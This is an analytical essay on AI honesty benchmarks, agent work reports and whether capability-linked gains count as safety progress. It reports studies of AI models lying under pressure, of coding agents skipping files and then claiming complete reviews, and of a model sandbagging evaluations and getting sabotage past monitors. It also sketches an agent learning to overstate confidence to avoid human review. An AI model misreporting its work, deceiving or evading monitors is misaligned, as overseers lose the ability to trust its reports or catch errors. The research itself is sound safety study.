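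The team tested 30 widely used models and compared the results with training compute for 27 of them. Models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but also to lie in more scenarios. The rank correlation with compute was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty, measured as the share of scenarios without a lie.

The results for individual models are more persuasive than the correlation. Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 2 all had an accuracy of about 72%, but they lied in 28%, 54% and 63% of the scenarios, respectively. GPT-4.5 lied in 43.5% of them and GPT-4o in 44.5%, a difference of only one point despite the 50-point gain on PersonQA.

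Ren and colleagues also showed that models can become more honest without learning new facts. They tested two small, old models, Llama 2 7B and 13B. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score by 12.2% for the 7B model and 8.8% for the 13B model. A second method compared the models' activations under honest and dishonest prompts, then trained a small set of added parameters to push them towards the honest pattern. This raised the scores by 6.6% and 13.1%, respectively. Both models still lied often under either method.

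MASK doesn't measure hedging, though. The model whose answers vary between 1931, 1934 and 1928 has no stable belief about the bridge, so MASK would not count its unhedged "1931" as a lie.

### Models with no belief to betray

That scoring rule also affects the correlation with scale. Llama 3.2 1B had the lowest lying rate, 13% of scenarios, but it was explicitly honest in only 14%. In the rest, it evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Larger models have more consistent beliefs that they can contradict, so they could lie more often even if they were no more inclined to lie.

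The seven Qwen2.5 models, which come from one developer and differ in size, give an idea of how much this matters. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, and the last covers only scenarios in which a model had a belief and took a position.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Honest | Lied | Evaded or no belief | Lies among clear statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.8% | 15.9% | 15.4% | 68.7% | 49% |
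| 1.5 billion | 28.8% | 25.7% | 26.9% | 47.4% | 51% |
| 3 billion | 46.8% | 30.7% | 33.8% | 35.5% | 52% |
| 7 billion | 51.6% | 28.9% | 39.0% | 32.1% | 57% |
| 14 billion | 64.4% | 26.5% | 47.7% | 25.8% | 64% |
| 32 billion | 63.7% | 28.7% | 43.9% | 27.4% | 60% |
| 72 billion | 66.0% | 23.2% | 49.2% | 27.6% | 68% |

Lying more than tripled from the smallest model to the largest, but among clear statements it rose only from 49% to 68%. Much of the increase comes from larger models more often having a belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues ran a similar check on all the models, leaving out cases without a belief, the correlation between compute and honesty stayed negative but weakened. It disappeared when they ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once. So the evidence that scale makes models less honest is fairly weak, though there is much better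 evidence that it doesn't make them more honest. *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, a summary of the work, makes the milder claim that more capable models "do not necessarily become more honest".

More recent scores vary widely by developer. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard based on 500 private scenarios, gives honesty scores of 82 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 95 for Claude Sonnet 4, both with extended reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental scored 56 and GPT-4.5 scored 57. The scenario writers worked adversarially against a list of 2024 models, so the prompts may be easier for later models, but that doesn't explain a gap of almost 40 points between models released a few months apart.

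*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview by an independent researcher, has since rerun the benchmark on seven newer frontier models, though it gives no figures or model names. Most of the seven continue the old pattern of high accuracy and low honesty. Two are far more honest than their compute would predict, and they are also at or near the top on accuracy. If the full results confirm this, high capability is compatible with honesty but doesn't guarantee it.

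Some of what MASK counts as lying may be obedience. According to Scale Labs, 15% to 25% of the prompts in most categories explicitly request the false position, as do about half of the disinformation prompts. More capable models follow instructions better, so they might score as less honest. Ren and colleagues excluded obvious fiction and role-play, and they asked GPT-4o afterwards, with the pressure removed, whether it had lied. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. This is good evidence that GPT-4o knew its statements were false, but weaker evidence that it intended to deceive, since an employee who writes a misleading press release on request also knows that it is false.

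### Training models to confess

If a model can admit to a lie when asked, a developer might be able to train it to do so without being asked. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in work published in December 2025. Yona and colleagues cite this experiment, in which confession worked for deliberate violations but not for hallucinations.

The difference makes sense because the two confessions require different information. A model that has broken a rule can usually find the evidence in the text it is working from, which includes both the rule and its own actions. A model that gave the wrong date for a bridge has no such record, and rewarding it for honesty can't supply one. On this view, training can change whether a model conceals a violation, but hallucination comes from a missing ability.

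Probes and repeated sampling can partly separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones, so the model has some signal it could use when confessing errors, though perhaps its training never taught it to. Researchers could test this by training a model to confess factual errors specifically, then comparing its confessions with the best probe on the same model. If the probe caught many errors that the confessions missed, the model would still be failing to report errors it had a signal for. If both caught about the same number, the confessions would already be using the available signal, and only a better signal would help.

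### Agents that say they have finished

Coding agents allow a cleaner test of reporting because a log records everything they did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on five reviewing jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of maths proofs. The files for each job fitted within every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The researchers asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review, and counted a file as read if even one line unique to it reached the model.

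Agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent gave a misleading report, either claiming a complete review or not mentioning the gap. The table covers the two largest families, with 100 runs per model.

| Model | Runs with a file unread | Misleading reports among those runs | Misleading reports among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 83% | 62% |
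| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 75% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 96% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 | 90% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 95% | 56% |

This is the same pattern as with hallucination rates. GPT-5.6 Sol misled its user less often than Luna did because it more often read everything. When it left something out, it was about as likely as Luna to hide the omission. Among incomplete runs, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on how often reports were misleading in either family. Three models per family is a small sample, and Opus 5 clearly did better than Sonnet 5. But Fable 5 did worse than Opus 5 even though it finished more of its reviews. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the job to subagents made them read more files but did not make them more honest.

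Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%.

OpenAI had already tried to correct a similar fault. After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, the company trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. Smyth and colleagues note that the GPT-5.6 models came out after that work and still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Learning to admit that a task is impossible may not teach a model to admit that it skipped part of a tedious one. Smyth and colleagues suspect that graders in training can't tell finished work from a convincing claim of finished work, though they didn't test this.

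Some agents recognize that a claim is false before making it. *Trilemma* (2026) describes agents that have to choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing their task. Among the open-weight models, 41 of 140 agents made false claims, and 20 of those 41 had already acknowledged in their written reasoning that the claim was false. Of those 20, 18 then explained the doubt away, and 12 of them eventually treated the claim as true. The commercial models made explicit false claims less often (4 of 20 agents for Claude Opus 5 and 2 of 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol), but with so few agents the difference could be partly chance.

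An agent can also misreport its work when it succeeds at the task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports confirmed false completion claims ranging from 17 for Anthropic's Opus to 55 for its Sonnet, and every model made some of them in runs that passed in full.

The problem is common outside tests too. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 reports from real programming sessions and found an unfaithful claim in 37% of them. In one session, an agent said its fix would make sure certain database tables existed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new routine discarded every command it was supposed to run. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis by Tang and others in which inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the problems in such sessions. This doesn't necessarily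 mean that inaccurate reports became more frequent, since other problems may have become rarer.

These claims are much easier to check than a remembered date. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the log. On 419 reports, its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 93% averaged over faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The team also labelled the test reports, so an outside test could well give a lower figure.

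### When a model recognises a test

A more capable model may be better at noticing that it is being tested, and it could behave well only because of that. Its honesty score would then rise with capability while its conduct with real users stayed the same. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by having people write the scenarios and avoiding giveaways such as "John Doe" and "ABC Company". Smyth and colleagues used neutral requests and each developer's own software. They argue that if agents overclaim more when they think nobody is watching, the measured rates are a lower bound.

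That answers the objection that the tests exaggerate the problem. It doesn't help with comparisons between models, because a model that is better at spotting tests would look more honest than it is. This could have affected both Claude Sonnet 4's 95 on MASK and Opus 5's 59%. Yang and colleagues' 37% avoids this problem because it comes from sessions that nobody staged. But it is a single figure for all the agents in the sample, so it doesn't show whether the newer ones report their work more honestly.

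## If a property improves with capability, can work on it still be safety progress?

Models usually give fewer false answers as they learn more, and developers report the drop as a safety result. The best-known objection to this comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide for researchers who want to reduce the risk of catastrophes caused by AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika both later worked on the safetywashing study.

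Hendrycks and Mazeika describe a researcher who starts with model A and tries to raise its score on a safety test. Model B scores higher with the same general capability, while model C scores higher but is also more capable. They argue that only B is clearly an improvement, because C's extra capability could make the world safer or more dangerous. They call this extra capability a capabilities externality, after the economists' word for a side effect that falls on other people.

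The danger from more capable models comes from misuse and loss of control. A smarter model makes fewer careless mistakes, but it is also more useful to someone who wants to do harm, and knowing more doesn't make it honest or kind. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes OpenAI's model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also the company's first model to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Fewer false answers would help the people who ask it questions, but wouldn't make it less useful to a hacker.

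Hendrycks and Mazeika apply this objection to only part of truthfulness. They split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and say that researchers who want a clear safety gain should work on the last two, because raising accuracy plainly advances capability. Their list of open safety problems includes making models' uncertainty calibrated and easy to interpret, which they compare to keeping the dials in a chemical plant accurate, since operators who can't trust the dials will ignore the warnings. Ren and colleagues note that most arguments against calibration research are that it is too easy or not important enough. So the objection applies when a model hallucinates less because it has learned more facts, but hardly applies when its calibration improves at the same accuracy.

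*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a forum post published alongside the safetywashing study, adds a second objection. The "bitter lesson" is computer scientist Richard Sutton's name for the pattern in which AI methods that exploit growing computing power overtake methods built for a fixed amount of it. The post argues that safety problems which shrink as models improve will mostly solve themselves, so safety researchers should work on those that won't. It also warns that little computing power may be set aside for safety during a period when AI systems are rapidly automating AI research, and argues that researchers shouldn't use it on goals that amount to making models smarter.

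The two objections are in slight tension. The second assumes that capability will improve whatever safety researchers do, in which case one calibration project can't add much to the danger. If the project does speed up capability, it should also reduce false answers sooner. Someone could still hold both views by arguing that losing a few months to prepare for misuse matters more than getting better answers a few months earlier. Correlations between benchmarks can't settle that, because it is a judgment about which harms are worse.

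### Users are safer whatever the cause

A patient who asks a model about a drug dose benefits from a correct answer, whether a safety team or a bigger training run made the model more accurate. Similarly, we count cars as safer when fewer people die in them, even if the reason is better steel rather than better brakes. On this view, discounting a safety gain because it came from greater capability confuses who deserves credit with whether anyone is safer.

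Ren and colleagues reply that improving one property doesn't necessarily reduce total risk, since the same progress makes catastrophic misuse easier. This is a good reply to a company that calls its whole model safer, but it doesn't really answer the narrower claim that the model gives fewer dangerous answers about drugs.

A better reply concerns how people use the more accurate model. Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow a rough formula from safety engineering:

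$$\text{risk} = \text{hazard} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{vulnerability}.$$

False answers are the hazard here, and people are exposed when they act on answers without checking them. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, and users act on 40 of the 100 without checking. If those 40 are as likely to be wrong as the rest, users will act on about eight false answers. The next model gets only 10 wrong, but users trust it more and act on 90 answers without checking. They now act on about nine false answers, although the model makes half as many mistakes.

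These numbers are invented, and trust may not grow that fast. But Yona and colleagues point out that answers get harder for users to verify as models become more sophisticated, and for that reason they call honest communication of uncertainty a safety requirement. Suppose the second model also marked its 20 least certain answers, and these included eight of its ten mistakes. Users who checked only those 20 would act on just two false answers. The patient's argument gives a good reason to count accuracy as a benefit, but an honest signal of which answers to doubt keeps that benefit from shrinking as trust grows.

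### Scale may be too slow

A problem that scale will eventually solve can do a lot of harm in the meantime. Suppose a service answers a million questions a year, 20% of them wrongly, and progress in general capability halves that share every two years. A research team finds a method that halves the error rate immediately and goes on halving it in later models. The number of false answers avoided, as a multiple of one year's questions, is

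$$\int_0^\infty (0.20-0.10)\,2^{-t/2}\,dt \;=\; \frac{0.2}{\ln 2} \;\approx\; 0.29.$$

The method avoids about 290,000 false answers, half of them in the first two years. Two years of ordinary progress would have brought the same improvement, but getting it earlier matters to anyone who relied on the service during those years. If ordinary progress took 20 years to halve the error rate, the method would avoid ten times as many false answers.

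Both versions of this example would show a perfect rank correlation between capability and accuracy, so we can't use the correlation to decide whether to wait. The drift in models' long prose, discussed earlier, shrinks so slowly with scale that waiting for scale to fix it won't work.

The safetywashing study mentions the slope of the line relating a benchmark to capability but judges benchmarks mainly by correlation. In a closely related comment on the forum post, nostalgebraist argued that the slope is what matters, since a company can use a metric for safetywashing only if the metric rises a lot when capability rises. A company whose model improved from 30.2% to 30.1% would have nothing to advertise, even if the metric correlated perfectly with capability.

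adamk replied in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* that the team hadn't thought very closely about slopes versus correlations, and had used correlations to have one standard measure across benchmarks. He agreed with the substance. When scores barely differ between weak and strong models, he wrote, targeted safety work will usually produce much larger gains than capability does, so a company couldn't easily hide behind capability. He added that this isn't always true. A benchmark's scores may also barely move for reasons that have nothing to do with its quality.

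Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves give a reason to start safety work early. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense, based on several technologies, which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. Adding safety features later costs more and is sometimes impossible. If that applies to AI, a working method for expressing doubt is worth having before hospitals and law firms build their procedures around models that always sound sure.

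The remaining reply is about who should do the work. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to weigh how neglected a problem is, because another person on a crowded problem adds less. That may be good advice for choosing a project, but a result on a crowded problem is no less a safety gain.

### A correlation is not a property of a method

A method could reduce false answers without changing a model's capability, even if more capable models may tend to give fewer false answers. In the same way, a diet lowers weight without making anyone shorter, although height and weight are strongly correlated across people. OpenAI's change from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini comes close to a real example, at least on SimpleQA, where the hallucination rate fell sharply while accuracy hardly changed.

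Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest testing such methods by measuring and reporting their effects on both the safety score and general capability. They give an example from anomaly detection in image classifiers. More accurate classifiers are usually better at detecting unfamiliar images, but detection can be improved well beyond what accuracy would predict. The correlation across models is the baseline for measuring that improvement, so it doesn't rule the improvement out.

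Training a model to decline obscure questions can make it evasive about common knowledge, or less helpful with reasoning and coding, so Yona and colleagues recommend testing it on those tasks too. If these tests show that general capability went up, the method may be capability research. If it went down, the method traded some capability for fewer hallucinations.

They also set a stricter condition, that the method should give more right answers at the same error rate. Otherwise, a company could simply make its model decline more often, which reduces errors by making the model less useful. gpt-5-thinking-mini is hard to judge by that standard, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o4-mini, given a different instruction, could have declined the questions it got wrong just as well.

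Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep holding the model fixed once a metric becomes popular. This is a fair worry about leaderboards, but a less convincing reason to doubt a careful experiment that did hold the model fixed.

Another commenter, shash42, questioned what the correlations measure. The correlations describe how AI has progressed so far. Later models tend to be more capable and to include more safety work, which could produce a correlation by itself. If developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their strongest models, tests of that knowledge would start to look correlated with capability too. shash42 also warned that someone could lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with the right safety training.

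adamk largely agreed. He wrote that nobody should read the correlations as causal, or assume that they will hold for more capable models or new safety techniques, and defended them as a practical starting point for finding out which problems scale won't solve. He thought the method worked best within one class of models, meaning models that developers trained with a similar mix of techniques. An earlier draft of the paper had put more weight on this idea.

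shash42's point creates a problem for the definition of progress as well as for the measurement. Take the earlier example of a model that gets 12% of questions wrong when typical models of its capability get 20% wrong. If a new method produced that gain and every company uses it a year later, typical models get 12% wrong too, and the method no longer counts as differential progress. The forum post even sets this as a goal, since its authors say the ideal is to find training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. A high correlation can therefore mean that a problem never needed safety work, or that the work succeeded and everyone adopted it. Telling the two apart requires knowing how developers trained the models, which outsiders usually don't.

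### What correlates today may separate later

According to the post, today's correlations with capability will probably change. A footnote says that TruthfulQA seemed less correlated with scale among weaker models than it does now, and predicts the same change for sycophancy. The post also says that a benchmark highly correlated with capability might fail to capture the safety property, including how that property could diverge from capability.

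The most worrying way for that to happen involves deception. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that smarter agents are better at deceiving people, and that systems may have reasons to evade their monitors. Their example is Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to cut emissions only during tests. Similarly, an agent's work might go to a human reviewer whenever it reports low confidence. If training rewards the agent for finishing jobs, and reviews slow it down, it could learn to report high confidence. Its calibration on a standard question set might remain excellent, because reporting low confidence there doesn't trigger a review.

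Some other forms of openness have already got worse. OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and could sometimes get sabotage past the company's monitors. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. Although the evasion results come mostly from tests in which testers told it to evade monitoring, they still clearly show one safety property falling while others rose.

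This is a good reason to keep measuring properties that seem to improve without dedicated work. But the possibility that calibration will stop improving with capability in 2030 doesn't make a gain in accuracy today a differential gain. It supports keeping people and tests ready for the problem, a more modest conclusion than some defenders of hallucination research might like.

### What companies want anyway

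A company selling an assistant loses customers when the assistant invents legal cases or medical facts, so the company has every reason to reduce hallucinations without help from charities or governments. Yona and colleagues agree that model providers already have strong incentives to make their models as knowledgeable as possible. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's criteria, a problem is more likely to be neglected when solving it serves values that markets don't reward. Customers already pay for models that know more facts, which weakens the case for spending scarce safety money on making models more knowledgeable.

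Companies don't necessarily want models to express honest doubt. According to Yona and colleagues, providers are often unwilling to give up the correct answers that a cautious model would withhold. They also consider the objection that users like decisive answers and may mistake constant hedging for incompetence. They reply that a model can express doubt about a specific detail, such as one date or one line of code, without disrupting the rest of the answer.

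Under the scoring rule from earlier, the more someone loses from a wrong answer, the surer a model should be before it answers, and a company and its users can lose very different amounts. A company might lose half as much from a wrong answer as it gains from a right one, because most users never notice the mistake, so it would want its model to answer whenever its confidence is above 33%. A user choosing a drug dose might lose nine times as much as they would gain, so they would want an answer only above 90%. Between those thresholds, the company benefits from an answer that the user would be better off without. Showing the model's confidence would let the user decide, but the company gains little from showing it if a rival's model sounds surer.

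Public benchmarks don't do much to close this gap. AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers but not refusals, and it scores a wrong answer the same whether or not the model warned that it might be wrong. A company that taught its model to give accurate warnings, without changing which questions it answers, would probably see little change in its score.

Capability gains can also be presented as safety, and Ren and colleagues describe three ways this happens. Companies want to look responsible, especially when the public or regulators are pressing them. Researchers describe ordinary work as safety work to please grantmakers. And people tend to accept work from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety research, even if it would pass as a standard capability paper under other authors' names.

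OpenAI's page of safety results has some features of the first. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* reports that the company launched the page, which includes hallucination rates, in response to claims that it wasn't taking safety seriously. But the page also has results on harmful content and jailbreaks, which are much harder to improve just by making a model bigger. OpenAI also published the rise in hallucinations from o1 to o3 in a system card, and a company interested only in appearances would probably have left that out.

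### Uncertainty as a capability

Research on uncertainty may itself be capability research. Yona and colleagues argue for this, though they present it as a reason to do the work. Agents that can search the web don't need to remember everything, which solves what they call the storage problem, but the agents still have to decide when to search and how far to trust what they find. Yona and colleagues call awareness of uncertainty the "control layer" for those decisions.

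Suppose an agent faces 100 questions, knows the answers to 60, and can make only 40 searches. Suppose also that searching always finds the right answer and guessing never does. If the agent can't tell which answers it knows, it can only choose which questions to search at random. On average, 16 searches go to the 40 questions it doesn't know, so it gets 76 right. If it knows exactly which 40 it doesn't know, it gets all 100 right. Its score on an agent benchmark would rise by 24 points, although the model hasn't learned any new facts. An agent that searched every time would also get 100, but would need two and a half times as many searches. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which current search agents search far too often.

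The second decision is what to believe when a web page contradicts the model's memory. Say the page is right 70% of the time, the model is 90% sure of its own answer, and exactly one of them is correct. If their errors are independent, the chance that the model is right is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.3}{0.9\times0.3+0.1\times0.7}\approx 0.79,$$

and it should stick with its answer. If the model's real chance of being right was 50%, the same calculation gives 0.30 and it should believe the page. A model that is 90% sure of everything would reject the page both times.

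Researchers can also use better uncertainty estimates in training. Yona and colleagues mention studies that improved a model's reasoning by using its internal signals, including its confidence, as rewards in reinforcement learning. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard, this is a capabilities externality, and a researcher should report it as a downside.

For a human overseer, the same ability is a safety feature. If 40 of the agent's 100 answers are wrong and a reviewer has time to check 40, the reviewer catches about 16 errors with no signal of doubt and all 40 with a perfect one. The arithmetic is the same as for the 40 searches, so whether the signal counts as safety or capability depends on who gets to act on it, not on the signal alone.

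An agent can use its uncertainty without telling anyone. It might search until it feels sure and then hand over a confident report, without telling the reviewer which parts were uncertain. An overseer needs the output to include that uncertainty in a form that a busy person can read. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest statements such as a 60% chance of one event if another happens, and 25% if it doesn't. Yona and colleagues argue that expressing uncertainty enables human oversight by inviting people to verify an answer or use their own judgment. The case for calling a project safety work is much weaker if it improves only the agent's private decisions about searching than if it also shows the uncertainty to the user.

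Even showing a model's doubt can backfire. If a model hedges on half its sentences, reviewers may stop reading the hedges, a problem safety engineers call alarm fatigue. If the hedges look reliable but aren't, companies may give the model jobs they would otherwise have withheld. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika discussed the objection that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads to earlier deployment. They thought the objection had little force while many companies lacked credible safety efforts, but said researchers should watch for the problem later. Agents now do far more unsupervised work than they did then.

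Hendrycks and Mazeika offer two standards. The milder one is that research should improve the balance between safety and capability, which they also call a ratio. The stricter one is that it should avoid adding general capability at all. Uncertainty research for agents probably fails the stricter standard. It is hard to say whether it passes the milder one, because safety and capability have no common unit, and the ratio can't be calculated until someone decides how many points of agent performance one caught error is worth. A sensible compromise is to publish the effects on both safety and capability, as their test requires, so that readers can judge the tradeoff themselves.

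### Where developers put these measures

OpenAI treats hallucination as a safety matter. Its *Evaluations Hub* lists hallucination beside jailbreaks and harmful content, but describes the tests as measuring when a model makes factual errors, which is the same as measuring accuracy, or close to it. Ren and colleagues use a term from psychology, the jangle fallacy, for the mistake of believing that two things are different because they have different names.

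The seven headline points in the Astra card's safety overview cover cyber capability, jailbreaks, alignment, two kinds of monitoring issue, behaviour in browsers and workplaces, and high-risk conversations, but not hallucination. The overview mostly compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra got roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. This is evidence that Astra is safer than Sol, but not that it is safer than its capability would predict. OpenAI does guard against a different problem, overfitting to training data, in its tests of fixed jailbreaks, where half of the prompts came from an attacking model that it hadn't used to generate that data.

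Anthropic prefers the heading "honesty", which the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists among the safety evaluations, apart from the assessment of capabilities. Another of its cards has a chapter called "Honesty" that covers factual questions, multilingual factual questions, and false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of part of the alignment assessment for Mythos Preview, says Anthropic counts calibration as one component of honesty, along with asserting only what the model believes and not creating false impressions.

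In these documents, "calibration" can also mean something other than confidence matching accuracy. Anthropic credits Claude Sonnet 5 with better "calibration" in how it engages with potentially harmful requests, for example by raising concerns earlier in a conversation. A reader who sees that calibration improved should check which meaning applies.

Whether a measure is labeled safety or capability matters less than whether a model could improve its score just by knowing more. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a press article, describes the four kinds of measure that Anthropic uses for hallucination and honesty. The table also includes OpenAI's measures.

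| Measure | Developer's heading | Could more knowledge alone improve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors (OpenAI) | Safety evaluations | Yes |
| Factual questions (Anthropic) | Honesty | Yes, though declining to answer also helps |
| False premises (Anthropic) | Honesty | Partly, since the model has to know that the premise is false |
| Input hallucinations (Anthropic) | Honesty and hallucinations | Hardly, though reading instructions more carefully would help |
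| MASK (Anthropic) | Honesty | Hardly, since it compares statements with the model's own beliefs |

MASK is the only one of the five designed to separate honesty from knowledge. The safetywashing critique applies fully to both sets of factual questions when a company cites them as evidence of progress in safety research. It applies only partly to false premises and input hallucinations. A model that can spot a false premise might still go along with it to please the user, so a good score requires some willingness to disagree as well as knowledge.

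Comparing one release with the next has the same weakness as comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, reports that Opus 4.8 was quite a bit more honest than Opus 4.7, but also smarter and able to work on tasks for longer. The comparison supports calling Opus 4.8 more honest, but it doesn't by itself show differential progress.

The raw numbers are the right ones, though, for deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI says it uses its safety evaluations as one part of that decision. Whoever makes it needs to know how often the model will mislead people, and adjusting for capability would obscure that.
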